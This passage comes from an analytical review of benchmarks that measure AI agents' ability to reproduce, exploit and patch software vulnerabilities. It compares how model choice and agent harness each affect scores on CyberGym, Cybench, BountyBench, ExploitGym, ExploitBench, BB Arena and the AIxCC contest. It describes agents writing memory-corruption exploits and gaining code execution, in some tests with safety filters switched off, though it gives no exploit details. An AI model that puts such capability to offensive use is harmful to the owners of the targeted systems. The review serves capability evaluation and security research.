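Wang and colleagues note that GPT-5 also did better on the reproduction task and suggest that this makes CyberGym a reliable proxy for real-world ability. Two models are weak evidence for that claim, because reproduction scores with no bearing on discovery would still rank two models correctly half the time. The agreement also depends on GPT-5's reasoning setting, because with minimal reasoning it scored below GPT-4.1 on reproduction.

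### From 18% to 97%

Anthropic reported a score of 28.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 11.0 points above Claude Sonnet 4's score in the CyberGym paper. The harness had changed as well as the model, so the new model may not explain the whole gain. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a harness that let the model work with up to 200,000 tokens of context (a token is a word or part of one). When the model had used 180,000 tokens, the harness summarised the work so far and continued from the summary, up to ten times. In OpenHands, Wang and colleagues had capped each reply at 2,048 tokens and each attempt at 100 rounds. Both setups had a budget of about $2 per attempt.

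Anthropic also ran the older Claude Sonnet 4 in its new harness, where it scored higher than it had in the paper. Anthropic hypothesizes that "more effective scaffolding" and looser token limits explain the difference. Since the model was the same, some of the 11.0-point rise must come from the harness and its settings, and only the rest from the change from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem*, by the security company depthfirst, uses the remark about scaffolding to explain the whole rise, which goes further than Anthropic did.

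Anthropic compared Claude models in the same harness. Sonnet 4.5 beat Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 under the same cost limit, and it beat the more expensive Opus 4.1 even though Opus 4.1 had no cost limit. Anthropic had assigned researchers to make Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and patching vulnerabilities, so some of the improvement from swapping models probably comes from training aimed at tasks like these.

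The ranking of models here also depends on what counts as success. Anthropic also recorded how often the models crashed the patched program, which means they had found a different bug from the one described. With thirty attempts per task, newer models did this less often than older ones, which Anthropic attributes to their being better at hitting the intended target. Using that measure as a test of discovery would have almost reversed the ranking.

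By August 2026 the top score had reached 97%. The table shows the main steps and the harness used for each. The scores for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are from Wizwand's *Security Analysis on CyberGym*, a page that collects results. Those for GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 are from a similar site, LLM Stats, and those for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are from *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The Microsoft figure is from an unofficial wiki page, *CyberGym Benchmark*, and the last two rows are from the security company TrendAI.

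| Reported by | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (CyberGym paper) | Claude Sonnet 4 | OpenHands | 17.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's own | 28.9% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5 (high reasoning) | OpenHands | 39.4% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's own | 50.6% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | SageAgent | 60.2% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's own | 66.6% |
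| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's own | 83.1% |
| May 2026 | Several models | Microsoft's MDASH | 88.45% |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.1 | Not listed | 68.7% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Not listed | 81.8% |
| August 2026 | Not listed | Sangfor AI | 93.2% |
| August 2026 | Not listed | TrendAI's AESIR | 97.0% |

This series shows how much complete systems have improved, but it does not isolate the effect of swapping the model. GPT-5 scored 39.4% in OpenHands and 60.2% in SageAgent, a difference of 20.8 points, although it had the lower reasoning setting in SageAgent. That difference is larger than the range across the eleven models in 2025, and it suggests that the 2.2-point range across the four early harnesses may be specific to those harnesses. A system that depthfirst designed specifically for CyberGym had already reached about 53% in the GPT-5 era.

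Results labeled with the same harness can still come from different setups. In the CyberGym paper, GPT-5 with high reasoning solved 22.0% of the 300-task sample in OpenHands. Wizwand lists 39.4% for the same model and reasoning level, also in OpenHands. Random variation in which 300 tasks were chosen would account for only a few points of the gap, so something else must have differed, such as the version of OpenHands, the budget or the number of attempts.

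The number of attempts is a particular reason for caution when comparing scores, because Wang and colleagues count a task as solved on the official leaderboard if any one attempt succeeds. They list the agent, model and number of attempts in separate columns, but reports elsewhere often omit these details. LLM Stats ranks CyberGym results by model, and in June 2026 all seven of its scores were reported by the models' developers. TrendAI's ranking lists systems and their builders but has no column for the model.

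The difference of about 5 points between MDASH (88.45%) and Mythos Preview (83.1%) is a difference between two complete systems. The wiki page credits it to Microsoft's harness and calls Mythos Preview the "raw model". But MDASH combines several models, and Mythos Preview also ran in a harness. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) notes that Anthropic used its own harness for Mythos Preview and took competitors' scores from their published materials. To isolate the effect of Microsoft's harness, Microsoft would have to run MDASH with Mythos Preview alone, or someone would have to run MDASH's models in Anthropic's harness.

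Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are the closest pair to a model swap. Anthropic reported both scores for a single attempt per task and probably used the same harness. If so, the model effect is 16.5 points. Anthropic built that harness for its own models, so the result is weak evidence of how far Mythos Preview would lead in OpenHands or MDASH.

### Scores near the ceiling

A test can only separate two models on tasks that one solves and the other doesn't. Once the weaker model reaches 93%, the stronger one can lead by at most 7 points, which is less than the 8.5-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 in 2025. Very low scores also leave little room for models to differ, and in 2025 seven of the eleven models scored below 5%.

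Errors in the benchmark make high scores harder to interpret. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the vendor depthfirst, reports failures in which the description, the patch and the reference answer did not agree, or in which the agent triggered a different bug. It argues that these create a "noisy practical ceiling" below 100%, and that the difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than real ability. Because depthfirst has its own tests, it has some interest in moving customers off CyberGym, but the argument is sound. TrendAI's 97.0% shows that a system can get past most of these faults, but not whether it did so by understanding the bugs better or by learning the benchmark's quirks.

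Gibson (2026), in *TrendAI ranks first on CyberGym Agentic AI Security Benchmark*, reported that TrendAI led the previous leader by nearly 4 percentage points. Sangfor's system failed on about 102 tasks and TrendAI's on about 45, a difference of 57. About 60 tasks probably have a poor description, so a lead of this size could come largely from how the two systems handle poorly described tasks. However, the tasks behind this difference may not be the poorly described ones, and a good agent may find a bug despite a vague description.

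A ceiling can also create a false interaction between model and harness. Suppose two models solve 60% and 80% of the tasks in a simple harness, and a better harness lets each model solve half of the tasks it had failed. The scores rise to 80% and 90%, so the model effect falls from 20 points to 10. But the better harness cut both models' failures by the same proportion, and the weaker model still fails twice as often, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the harness makes up for a weaker model. When scores are high, comparing failure rates as well as success rates is therefore useful, though the faulty tasks will distort failure rates too.

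Anthropic dropped CyberGym from its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 because of saturation, and depthfirst recommends tests that start without a description, such as CyberGym-E2E. Another remedy is to grade how far a model gets, as Anthropic does in an internal test on 228 OSS-Fuzz projects. The model must find a vulnerability without hints and then show how much control it gives an attacker. A crash earns 0.2, and full control over what the program does next earns 1.0. Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 caused at least a crash in 79.4%, 80.0% and 78.7% of trials, so a pass-or-fail test of finding bugs would have shown little difference between them. But they earned the top grade 4, 13 and 17 times, respectively.

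## Model swaps on hacking contests and exploit-writing tasks

Hacking contests and exploit-writing tasks score an agent on what it does with a flaw after finding it. The agent has to obtain a secret, run its own code on the target or misuse a web service. Crashing the target earns little or no credit by itself.

### Cybench

For *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) collected 40 capture-the-flag puzzles from four professional-level contests. They rated each puzzle's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours.

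Eight models each attempted the puzzles once, using the same agent. At every step, the agent showed the model the task and its last three exchanges, asked for a written reflection and plan, and ran one command. An attempt ended after 15 steps. The limit on reply length was higher for OpenAI's o1-preview, because it often returned nothing under the normal limit. Keeping the normal limit would have understated what that model could do.

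The team also split each puzzle into smaller questions, such as which file contains the flaw. In separate runs, they asked the models these questions in order and measured the share they answered correctly.

| Model | Puzzles solved | Score on the smaller questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 36.8% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 46.8% |
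| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 8.2% |

Each puzzle is worth 2.5 points, so the best model solved only five more puzzles than the worst. Scores on the smaller questions span 38.6 points, and o1-preview has the highest. Without those questions as a guide, no model solved a puzzle that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes.

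Zhang, Perry and colleagues then ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o in four versions of the harness, this time counting the best of three attempts.

| Version of the harness | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Sonnet's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 17.5% | 0 |
| No written reflection or plan | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5 |
| Full terminal session | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0 |
| Web search added | 20.0% | 15.0% | 5.0 |

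The best version of the harness depended on the model. Sonnet did best with the terminal or web search, while GPT-4o did best in the standard harness and worst with the terminal. The effect of switching from the standard harness to the terminal differed between the two models by 10 points, or four puzzles. Zhang, Perry and colleagues suggest that the terminal and web search let an agent do more but also give it more to get wrong, so only some models benefit.

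Four puzzles out of 40 is weak evidence for that, but the runs with the smaller questions show the same pattern. In those runs, the terminal raised Sonnet's rate of finding the flag from 17.5% to 27.5% and lowered GPT-4o's from 22.5% to 20.0%.

These scores are now out of date. 机器之心's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), a November article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes scores above 80% on Cybench and CyberGym as commonplace for both open-weight and closed models. A model at 80% has only eight Cybench puzzles left to solve, so the benchmark can barely separate the top models. In July, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that the industry was already redesigning its tests of hacking ability.

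### BountyBench

The same Stanford group's next benchmark, *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), used real bugs instead of puzzles. It includes 40 flaws for which organisations had paid outside researchers rewards of between $10 and $30,485. One flaw let any user of a web platform delete another organisation's project because the platform did not check who made the request.

Each flaw has three tasks. In Detect, the agent must find a flaw without being told what it is. In Exploit, it gets the details of the flaw and must demonstrate the attack. In Patch, it must repair the code. Agents had up to three attempts at each task.

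Five models ran in a custom agent based on the Cybench agent. Two OpenAI models ran in OpenAI's Codex, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran in Claude Code.

| Harness | Model | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Custom agent | GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Custom agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Custom agent | o3 | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
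| Custom agent | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| Codex | o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Codex | o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Code | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |

The five custom-agent rows use the same harness with different models, as do the two Codex rows. The two o3 rows use the same model in different harnesses. The two Claude rows nearly do too, but the paper labels the model "Thinking", meaning with extended reasoning, only in the custom agent. Any other comparison, such as o4-mini in Codex against GPT-4.1 in the custom agent, changes both the model and the harness.

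On Exploit, the models in the custom agent differed by up to 30 points, while changing the harness raised o3's score by 10 points and lowered Claude's by 10. The harness mattered more on Patch, where the models differed by up to 25 points in the custom agent but moving o3 to Codex raised its score by 55. In Codex, o3 and o4-mini tied on Patch, although o3 led by 15 points on Exploit. Whether the model or the harness appears to matter more therefore depends on the task, even with the same bugs.

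Zhang, Ji and colleagues plausibly attribute this to Codex and Claude Code being coding products, whose special tools for reading and editing files help with repairs but not necessarily with attacks. Neither spending nor refusals explain o3's improvement, since its Exploit runs cost an estimated $34 in Codex and $196 in the custom agent, and it refused far more often in Codex.

Claude's lead over o3 on Exploit falls from 30 points in the custom agent to 10 when each model runs in its developer's own product. On Patch, the same change takes Claude from 25 points ahead to 2.5 points behind.

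### ExploitGym

An attacker can use most flaws in BountyBench as soon as they understand them. The memory bugs in ExploitGym (Wang, Schiller and colleagues) take much more work to exploit after the first crash. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 520 come from ordinary applications, 185 from V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) and 193 from the Linux kernel.

The agent gets the proof of concept (PoC), the source code, the compiled program and a description of the bug, but not the patch. In the main experiment, each agent had one two-hour attempt per task, with common defences in the target and the models' safety filters switched off. The agents could download standard software packages but had no general internet access.

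The team ran each model in the runner its developer recommends, and ran GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, in Claude Code. The table counts successes that used the intended bug. The last column shows how many successes remained when the team reran the successful tasks with common defences on.

| Runner | Model | Applications | V8 | Kernel | Total | With defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
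| Claude Code | Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 45 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Code | GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 21 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

The best-controlled model swap here is from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which both ran in the same version of Codex with the same prompt and reasoning setting. GPT-5.5 solved 66 more tasks (7.3% of the benchmark) and produced 22 kernel exploits, compared with 1 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks, but even if it had solved all of those, it would still have solved 30 fewer than GPT-5.5.

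Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6 by 142 tasks, again with the same version of the runner and the same reasoning setting. This comparison is slightly less controlled because the prompts may have differed. Anthropic ran both sets of trials, and its account of the results, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), describes the prompts as identical for all models. The ExploitGym paper lists one exception, an extra file of instructions for Mythos Preview. Nobody reports a run without that file, so its effect is unknown, though it seems unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

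Opus 4.7 came out after Opus 4.6 but solved only 7 tasks, compared with 15 for the older model. It spent an average of 14 minutes on each task, while Opus 4.6 spent 67. The team found from the transcripts that Opus 4.7 often judged a bug unexploitable and stopped. It also ran one reasoning setting lower. Its lower score may therefore have more to do with stopping early than with ability, and a harness that told it to continue might have changed the ranking.

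ExploitGym cannot settle that, because no model ran in two harnesses. For the same reason, the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 is a gap between two configurations, each with its own vendor's runner. The gap also depends on which solves and tasks are counted. Mythos Preview leads by 37 tasks on the main measure but by only 16, 226 to 210, if any route to the flag counts, and GPT-5.5 leads by 10 on the kernel tasks. The two configurations solved 91 tasks in common. Mythos Preview alone solved another 66 and GPT-5.5 alone solved 29, but each had only one attempt per task, so some of that split must be luck.

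The time limit also affects the measured gap between models. Wang, Schiller and colleagues gave the two Claude models they tested with Anthropic six hours instead of two. Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes within the first half hour and then made almost no progress. Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours, so a longer test would show a larger gap between the two models in the same harness.

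The defences in the last column include loading a program at unpredictable memory addresses and isolating part of V8's memory. They stopped 300 of the 369 successful exploits across all seven configurations, and only three models had exploits that still worked. GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.4 fell from 66 tasks to 18, but GPT-5.5 went from having about twice as many successes to seven times as many. Real targets usually have these defences on, so the results with defences are the relevant ones for an attacker. The counts are probably a little low, since an exploit might fail on a rerun by chance.

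### Nine models in one harness

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a smaller benchmark, makes the comparison that ExploitGym lacks by running nine models in its own runner, with the same prompt, the same six tools and a limit of 300 rounds. The tasks use 41 known V8 bugs, with all the usual defences enabled. Unlike in ExploitGym, the agent sees the patch.

The score records how far each model got through a series of steps. An agent has to reach the faulty code, trigger the bug, gain some control over memory inside V8's protected region, gain control over memory outside it, and finally run its own code. Programs check every step, without an AI judge. The table shows the number of bugs on which each model reached each step in the best of three runs.

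| Model | Triggered the bug | Control inside the region | Control outside it | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
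| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview had neither Claude Code nor the extra instruction file here, so its large lead on ExploitGym doesn't depend on either. Lee and Brumley attribute any difference in this table to the model, but their second experiment shows how much the gaps can change with the harness.

In that experiment, the runner coached the models by reminding them to submit their work, warning them when rounds were running out and asking them to continue if they stopped early. Coaching helped GPT-5.5, which gained control inside the protected region on 22 of the 41 bugs, up from 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. GPT-5.5 therefore went from 3 bugs behind Gemini to 14 ahead, an interaction of 17 bugs. Not all of this reflects how the models respond to coaching, since Gemini's coached runs also had about three times as many connection failures that ended them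 early. Opus 4.7, which often stopped early on ExploitGym, stayed at 12 even with the reminders to continue. This is some evidence that it lacked more than persistence, at least on V8.

Lee and Brumley also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex. It reached the same middle step on 20 bugs, for about $10 a run instead of $51, and ran its own code on one bug, which it had never done in the plain runner. Cheng and colleagues count two such bugs, based on the benchmark's online scoreboard. Lee and Brumley compare their count of one with Mythos Preview's 18 and conclude that the model matters far more than the vendor's harness.

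At the last step of the ladder, the evidence supports attributing the difference to the model. At lower steps, the harness accounts for a good part of it. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 22 bugs at the middle step when both use the plain runner, but switching GPT-5.5 to Codex recovers 7 of those. Nobody ran Mythos Preview in Codex or Claude Code on this benchmark, so it is unknown whether a vendor harness would have raised its score as well.

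### BB Arena

The newest comparison covers web services rather than memory bugs. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, a leaderboard updated on 25 November 2026, tests models on 100 private web and API labs, which are small systems with planted weaknesses. (An API is the interface through which programs use a service.) The agent gets no source code or hints. Each lab has four stages, and the agent must prove all four to solve the lab, with one retry allowed.

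Claude Opus 5 solved 22 labs, while Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, each solved 21. A one-lab lead is too small to call Opus 5 the best of the three. Grok 4.7 solved 18, and no other ranked model solved more than 12. DeepSeek solved the most labs on the first attempt, 17, and its whole run cost $33, compared with $923 for Opus 5.

BB Arena says its harness is neutral and the same for every model. If so, the table is a large model swap on tasks that the models are unlikely to have seen in training. However, only the operator has vouched for the harness, and no outside group has reproduced the results. The reasoning setting also varied, with Opus 5 and both Grok models run at "High" and DeepSeek at "Max". Effort can differ greatly even at the same setting. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol both ran at "High", but GPT-6 Sol used little more than a third as many tokens and solved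 5 labs, compared with 12 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The ranking also leaves out 11 of the 31 configurations tested because safety refusals stopped them in more than 10 labs, so it doesn't show how the leaders compare with those configurations.

BB Arena sells labs of this kind as training data for security AI, so it has a commercial interest in showing that current models fail at them. This is a reason to be cautious about the low scores overall, but there is less reason to distrust the ranking of the models, unless some of their developers are customers.

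### Exploit writing compared with reproducing bugs

Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview have been tested on both vulnerability reproduction and exploit writing. On CyberGym, which tests reproduction, they scored 66.6% and 83.1% in *CyberGym Benchmark*, a difference of 16.5 points. On ExploitGym, which tests exploit writing, they solved 1.7% and 17.5%, a difference of 15.8 points. Measured in percentage points, exploit writing separates the two models no better than reproduction does.

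That result is misleading because one pair of scores is near the top of the scale and the other near the bottom. Mythos Preview solved 1.25 times as many CyberGym tasks as Opus 4.6 but more than 10 times as many ExploitGym tasks. But ratios exaggerate differences between low scores. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) are a fairer measure because they treat both ends of the scale alike. Moving from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview multiplies the odds by about 2.5 on CyberGym and about 12 on ExploitGym. These figures are approximate because the two benchmarks used different harnesses, but the gap between them is wide.

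ExploitBench allows a stricter comparison because the bugs, the harness and the budget are the same at every step. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 10 bugs at triggering, 22 at gaining control inside the protected region, 19 at gaining control outside it and 18 at running code. The triggering gap would probably be larger on a harder test. Triggering was the easiest step to do without much skill, since the agents had the patch and many patches come with a test that exercises the bug. Mythos Preview also triggered all but 4 of the bugs, which left little room for a larger lead.

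If a team used this harness to judge how dangerous its bugs are and had to replace Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, it would still go from triggering 37 bugs to 27, and from 18 full exploits to none.

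## Model swaps in AIxCC systems and large bug-hunting pipelines

Most of the harnesses above run one model in one loop on one bug at a time. Systems that search whole codebases without supervision are larger. They run fuzzers alongside the model, call different models for different steps, and may switch to another model when a provider's service fails. Replacing "the model" in such a system can mean several things, and the system would have found some of its bugs without any model.

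The largest public test of these systems was the final of AIxCC, the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA held in August 2025. Each of the seven finalists had built a cyber reasoning system (CRS), which finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities without human help. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the results, the organisers' records and the code of all seven systems.

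### How the final worked

The final ran for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models, and nobody could touch a system after the round began. The organisers set 53 challenge projects and scored 48 of them. The scored projects contained 63 known vulnerabilities, 40 in C programs and 23 in Java. The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, drawing on historical ones, so that models could not have memorised them. Systems had to search the whole codebase in 16 of the scored projects and check a recent change to the code in the other 32.

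A PoC earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. Systems also received alerts from static-analysis tools, which examine code without running it, and earned up to 1 point for correctly judging whether an alert was real. Linking the PoC, patch and alert for the same flaw could earn up to 7 more points, but a wrong link reduced the score. PoCs, patches and judgements were worth less the later they were submitted, falling to half their value at the deadline, and a system that submitted many wrong answers lost part of its score for that challenge.

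Contest points are therefore a poor unit for comparing models. One extra bug is worth at most 2 points to a system that only proves it, but up to 16 to a system that also patches it, judges an alert about it and links these results. A slow model also scores less than a fast one that finds the same bugs.

### What the ranking shows about models

| Team | How its system used language models | What went wrong | Score |
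|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Many independent bug-finders and eight patching agents | Down on every challenge from one Java project | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | Mid-tier models, only where conventional tools fell short | No activity after phase 3 of 7 | 219.4 |
| Theori | Agents in charge of most steps | No activity after phase 4; lost 16.3 points for inaccuracy | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 23 separate strategies | Lost 13.5 points for inaccuracy | 153.7 |
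| Shellphish | Part of a system with 53 components | A configuration fault | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Supporting roles in a search built on fuzzing | A fault in submitting patches | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | Several models in parallel or as fallbacks | Ran out of resources and crashed | 9.6 |

Team Atlanta scored nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits, but it built most of that lead after its closest rivals' systems had stopped working. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 PoCs for a single flaw before it crashed. A better model would not have fixed that failure or the fault that left 42-b3yond-6ug with 14.2 points for patches. Zhang, Park and colleagues conclude that stability and accuracy decided the contest, and that a system that reliably applied standard techniques would have finished in the top three.

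Trail of Bits finished second, ahead of Theori, but this is very weak evidence that its cheaper models were good enough. The team avoided high-end reasoning models because it believed mid-tier models would be enough if it broke the problem into small, well-defined steps. Theori's system left far more to the models. Trail of Bits beat it by only 8.7 points, and Theori would have led by 7.0 without the penalties for inaccuracy. Both systems also stopped partway through.

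A contest without crashes would not have isolated the effect of the models either, because the seven teams also used different fuzzing setups, patching agents and submission strategies. The logs don't help much, since teams chose which ones to upload and did not have to put the entries in order. Zhang, Park and colleagues add that even with complete logs, it would be hard to credit a find to one technique because each system combined so many.

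### Bugs that a fuzzer finds anyway

Five of the seven teams developed two ways of finding bugs side by side. One was fuzzing, often with a model writing the starting inputs, or seeds. The other was an agent that picked out a suspicious piece of code and wrote an input to crash it. The two methods exchanged material. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that put every model-written input that failed to cause a crash into a folder shared with the fuzzer. The fuzzer altered these inputs and tried again, and the system deleted each one after ten minutes to keep the folder small. If an altered input then crashed the program, both methods had contributed to the find.

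Nobody can divide the credit for such a find, but many of the bugs did not need a language model at all. Zhang, Park and colleagues ran an ordinary parallel fuzzer, with no model, on the 63 vulnerabilities, and it found 34 (54%). It found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Inputs for the Java programs often have to follow a strict structure such as XML, which random changes tend to break. Many of the Java flaws also made a program hang or run out of memory, and fuzzers handle such flaws badly.

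These figures somewhat favor the fuzzer. It ran only on entry points that led to a known flaw, with 16 processor cores on each for up to six hours, and a bug counted if any of three runs found it. In the contest, a system had to divide its computing among sometimes dozens of entry points per project without knowing which ones led to a flaw.

A fuzzer that works whatever the model hides part of the difference between models. Suppose it finds a share f of the bugs, and models A and B on their own would find shares a and b. If the fuzzer and the models succeed independently of each other, then:

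- Score of the system with model A = 1 − (1 − f)(1 − a)
- Model effect in the system = (1 − f)(a − b)

For example, if A alone finds 60% of the bugs and B alone finds 40%, the gap is 20 points. Adding a fuzzer that finds 54% to both systems shrinks the gap to about 9 points overall, with 5 points on the C programs and about 17 on the Java programs. These figures assume that the fuzzer and the models find bugs independently, which is convenient but probably false. Swapping the models would change nothing if the fuzzer caught all the extra bugs that A finds, and the gap would stay at 20 points if it missed them all.

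The points that teams earned for PoCs fit this picture.

| Team | C programs | Java programs |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 52.6 | 27.0 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 49.1 | 21.1 |
| Shellphish | 31.4 | 16.5 |
| Trail of Bits | 31.0 | 21.3 |
| Theori | 22.7 | 31.6 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 22.6 | 29.7 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 0.0 |

42-b3yond-6ug, whose system searched mainly by fuzzing, came within 3.5 points of the winner on C but placed fifth on Java. The top two teams on Java were Theori and Fuzzing Brain, which relied heavily on models and did little to improve their fuzzers. The Java scores are more trustworthy than the C scores because the organisers released all but one of the Java flaws in the first two phases, when most systems were still running. Theori's C score was low partly because its system stopped early. With only seven teams, these results are suggestive at best, but they give a reason to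 expect that swapping the model in one of these systems would change its Java score much more than its C score.

### Several models in one system

Fuzzing Brain's system kept a ranked list of models, including ones from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. When a model failed to respond or returned an error, the system sent the same request to the next model on the list. Sheng and colleagues wrote their own software for routing requests because they found that off-the-shelf software broke down under the load of the contest, when providers limited requests or their servers were full.

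Falling back to a second model makes sense in a contest, but it interferes with comparing models by swapping them. Suppose a team runs the system once with model A listed first and model B second, then again with the order reversed. In each run, the second model handles a share q of the requests. If the score is linear in the number of requests each model handles, the measured difference will be only (1 − 2q) times the true difference between A and B. A fallback on 10% of requests shrinks the measured difference by a fifth. A team that wants to compare models has to switch the fallback off, or at least record which model answered each request.

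Redundancy has a similar effect. Team Atlanta ran eight patching agents of different designs and stopped as soon as one produced a valid patch. If each agent independently succeeded 30% of the time with one model and 50% with another, at least one of the eight would succeed 94.2% of the time with the first model and 99.6% with the second. The 20-point gap between the models would shrink to 5.4 points. Real agents tend to fail on the same hard bugs, so the gap would not shrink that far, but a system that makes many attempts at each bug will usually make a weaker model look better than it is.

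In other systems the models do different jobs, so the effect of a swap depends on which job the replaced model did. Lacrosse's patching workflow starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones when it fails. Replacing the cheap model with a better one might only lower the cost, without changing the number of patches. Fuzzing Brain asks three different models whether two PoCs show the same bug and treats them as duplicates if two of the three agree. Replacing one of those models would change how many redundant PoCs the system submits, but not which bugs it finds. Theori's system gives its agents a tool that reads the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, to estimate cheaply whether a suspected bug is real. The tool would stop working with a model whose provider does not reveal those probabilities.

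So a swap in a large system has to specify which model calls change. Changing all of them measures what the owner gains by moving to a new model, as Mozilla described when it found that each upgrade improved every stage of its pipeline. Changing only the calls in one role at a time shows where in the system the model matters. This takes more runs, but it could show, for instance, whether Trail of Bits was right to economise on models.

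### Rerunning the systems with one model changed

AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* links to the code of all seven finalist systems and offers the challenges, the competition's interface and the scoring program. Anyone with enough money can therefore make a matched comparison by running a system twice on the same challenges with a different model each time. Changing the model is mechanically easy in five of the systems, which use the LiteLLM library to send requests to several providers.

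However, running a complete system is expensive. At the contest's budget of $135,000 per team, three runs with each of two models would cost up to $810,000. Testing one component at a time is cheaper. OSS-CRS provides components from this kind of system that researchers can run separately. Zhang, Park and colleagues took their fuzzer and a small patching agent, MultiRetrieval, from OSS-CRS.

They also swapped the harness, comparing MultiRetrieval, which has prompts and code search designed for security patches, with Claude Code, a general coding agent. Both used the same version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and received a working PoC and the crash report for each of the 63 vulnerabilities. Each ran three times per bug, and a bug counted as patched if any run succeeded. Claude Code patched 33 bugs for $119.53 in model costs, and MultiRetrieval patched 31 for $221.69. In BountyBench, the same model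 had repaired far more bugs in Claude Code than in a custom agent. That agent was derived from one that solved hacking puzzles, whereas MultiRetrieval was built for patching, which may explain the difference between the two studies.

A model swap could use the same setup, keeping MultiRetrieval and changing the model. Running the model would probably cost a few hundred dollars. Checking the patches would cost more, because some of them compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests but were still wrong. Reviewing them by hand took two person-weeks.

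Sheng and colleagues on the Fuzzing Brain team launched a public leaderboard that ranks language models on finding and patching vulnerabilities, with tasks derived from the AIxCC data. Fixing the tasks removes one of the main faults of the contest as a comparison of models. The ranking would amount to a model swap only if every model also ran in the same harness with fallbacks off. The team's own system has 10 strategies for writing PoCs and 13 for writing patches, and it would have to use the same strategies for each model. The archive lists another candidate, the Cyber Reasoning Unified Model Benchmark System (CRUMBS). Its name suggests a common test for the models inside CRSs, but the archive doesn't describe its tasks or include any scores.

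The planted flaws in these challenges are now public, along with systems built to find them, so models trained since their release may have seen the answers. This is a problem for any new comparison, though the original contest avoided it.

### OpenAI's Linux kernel pipeline

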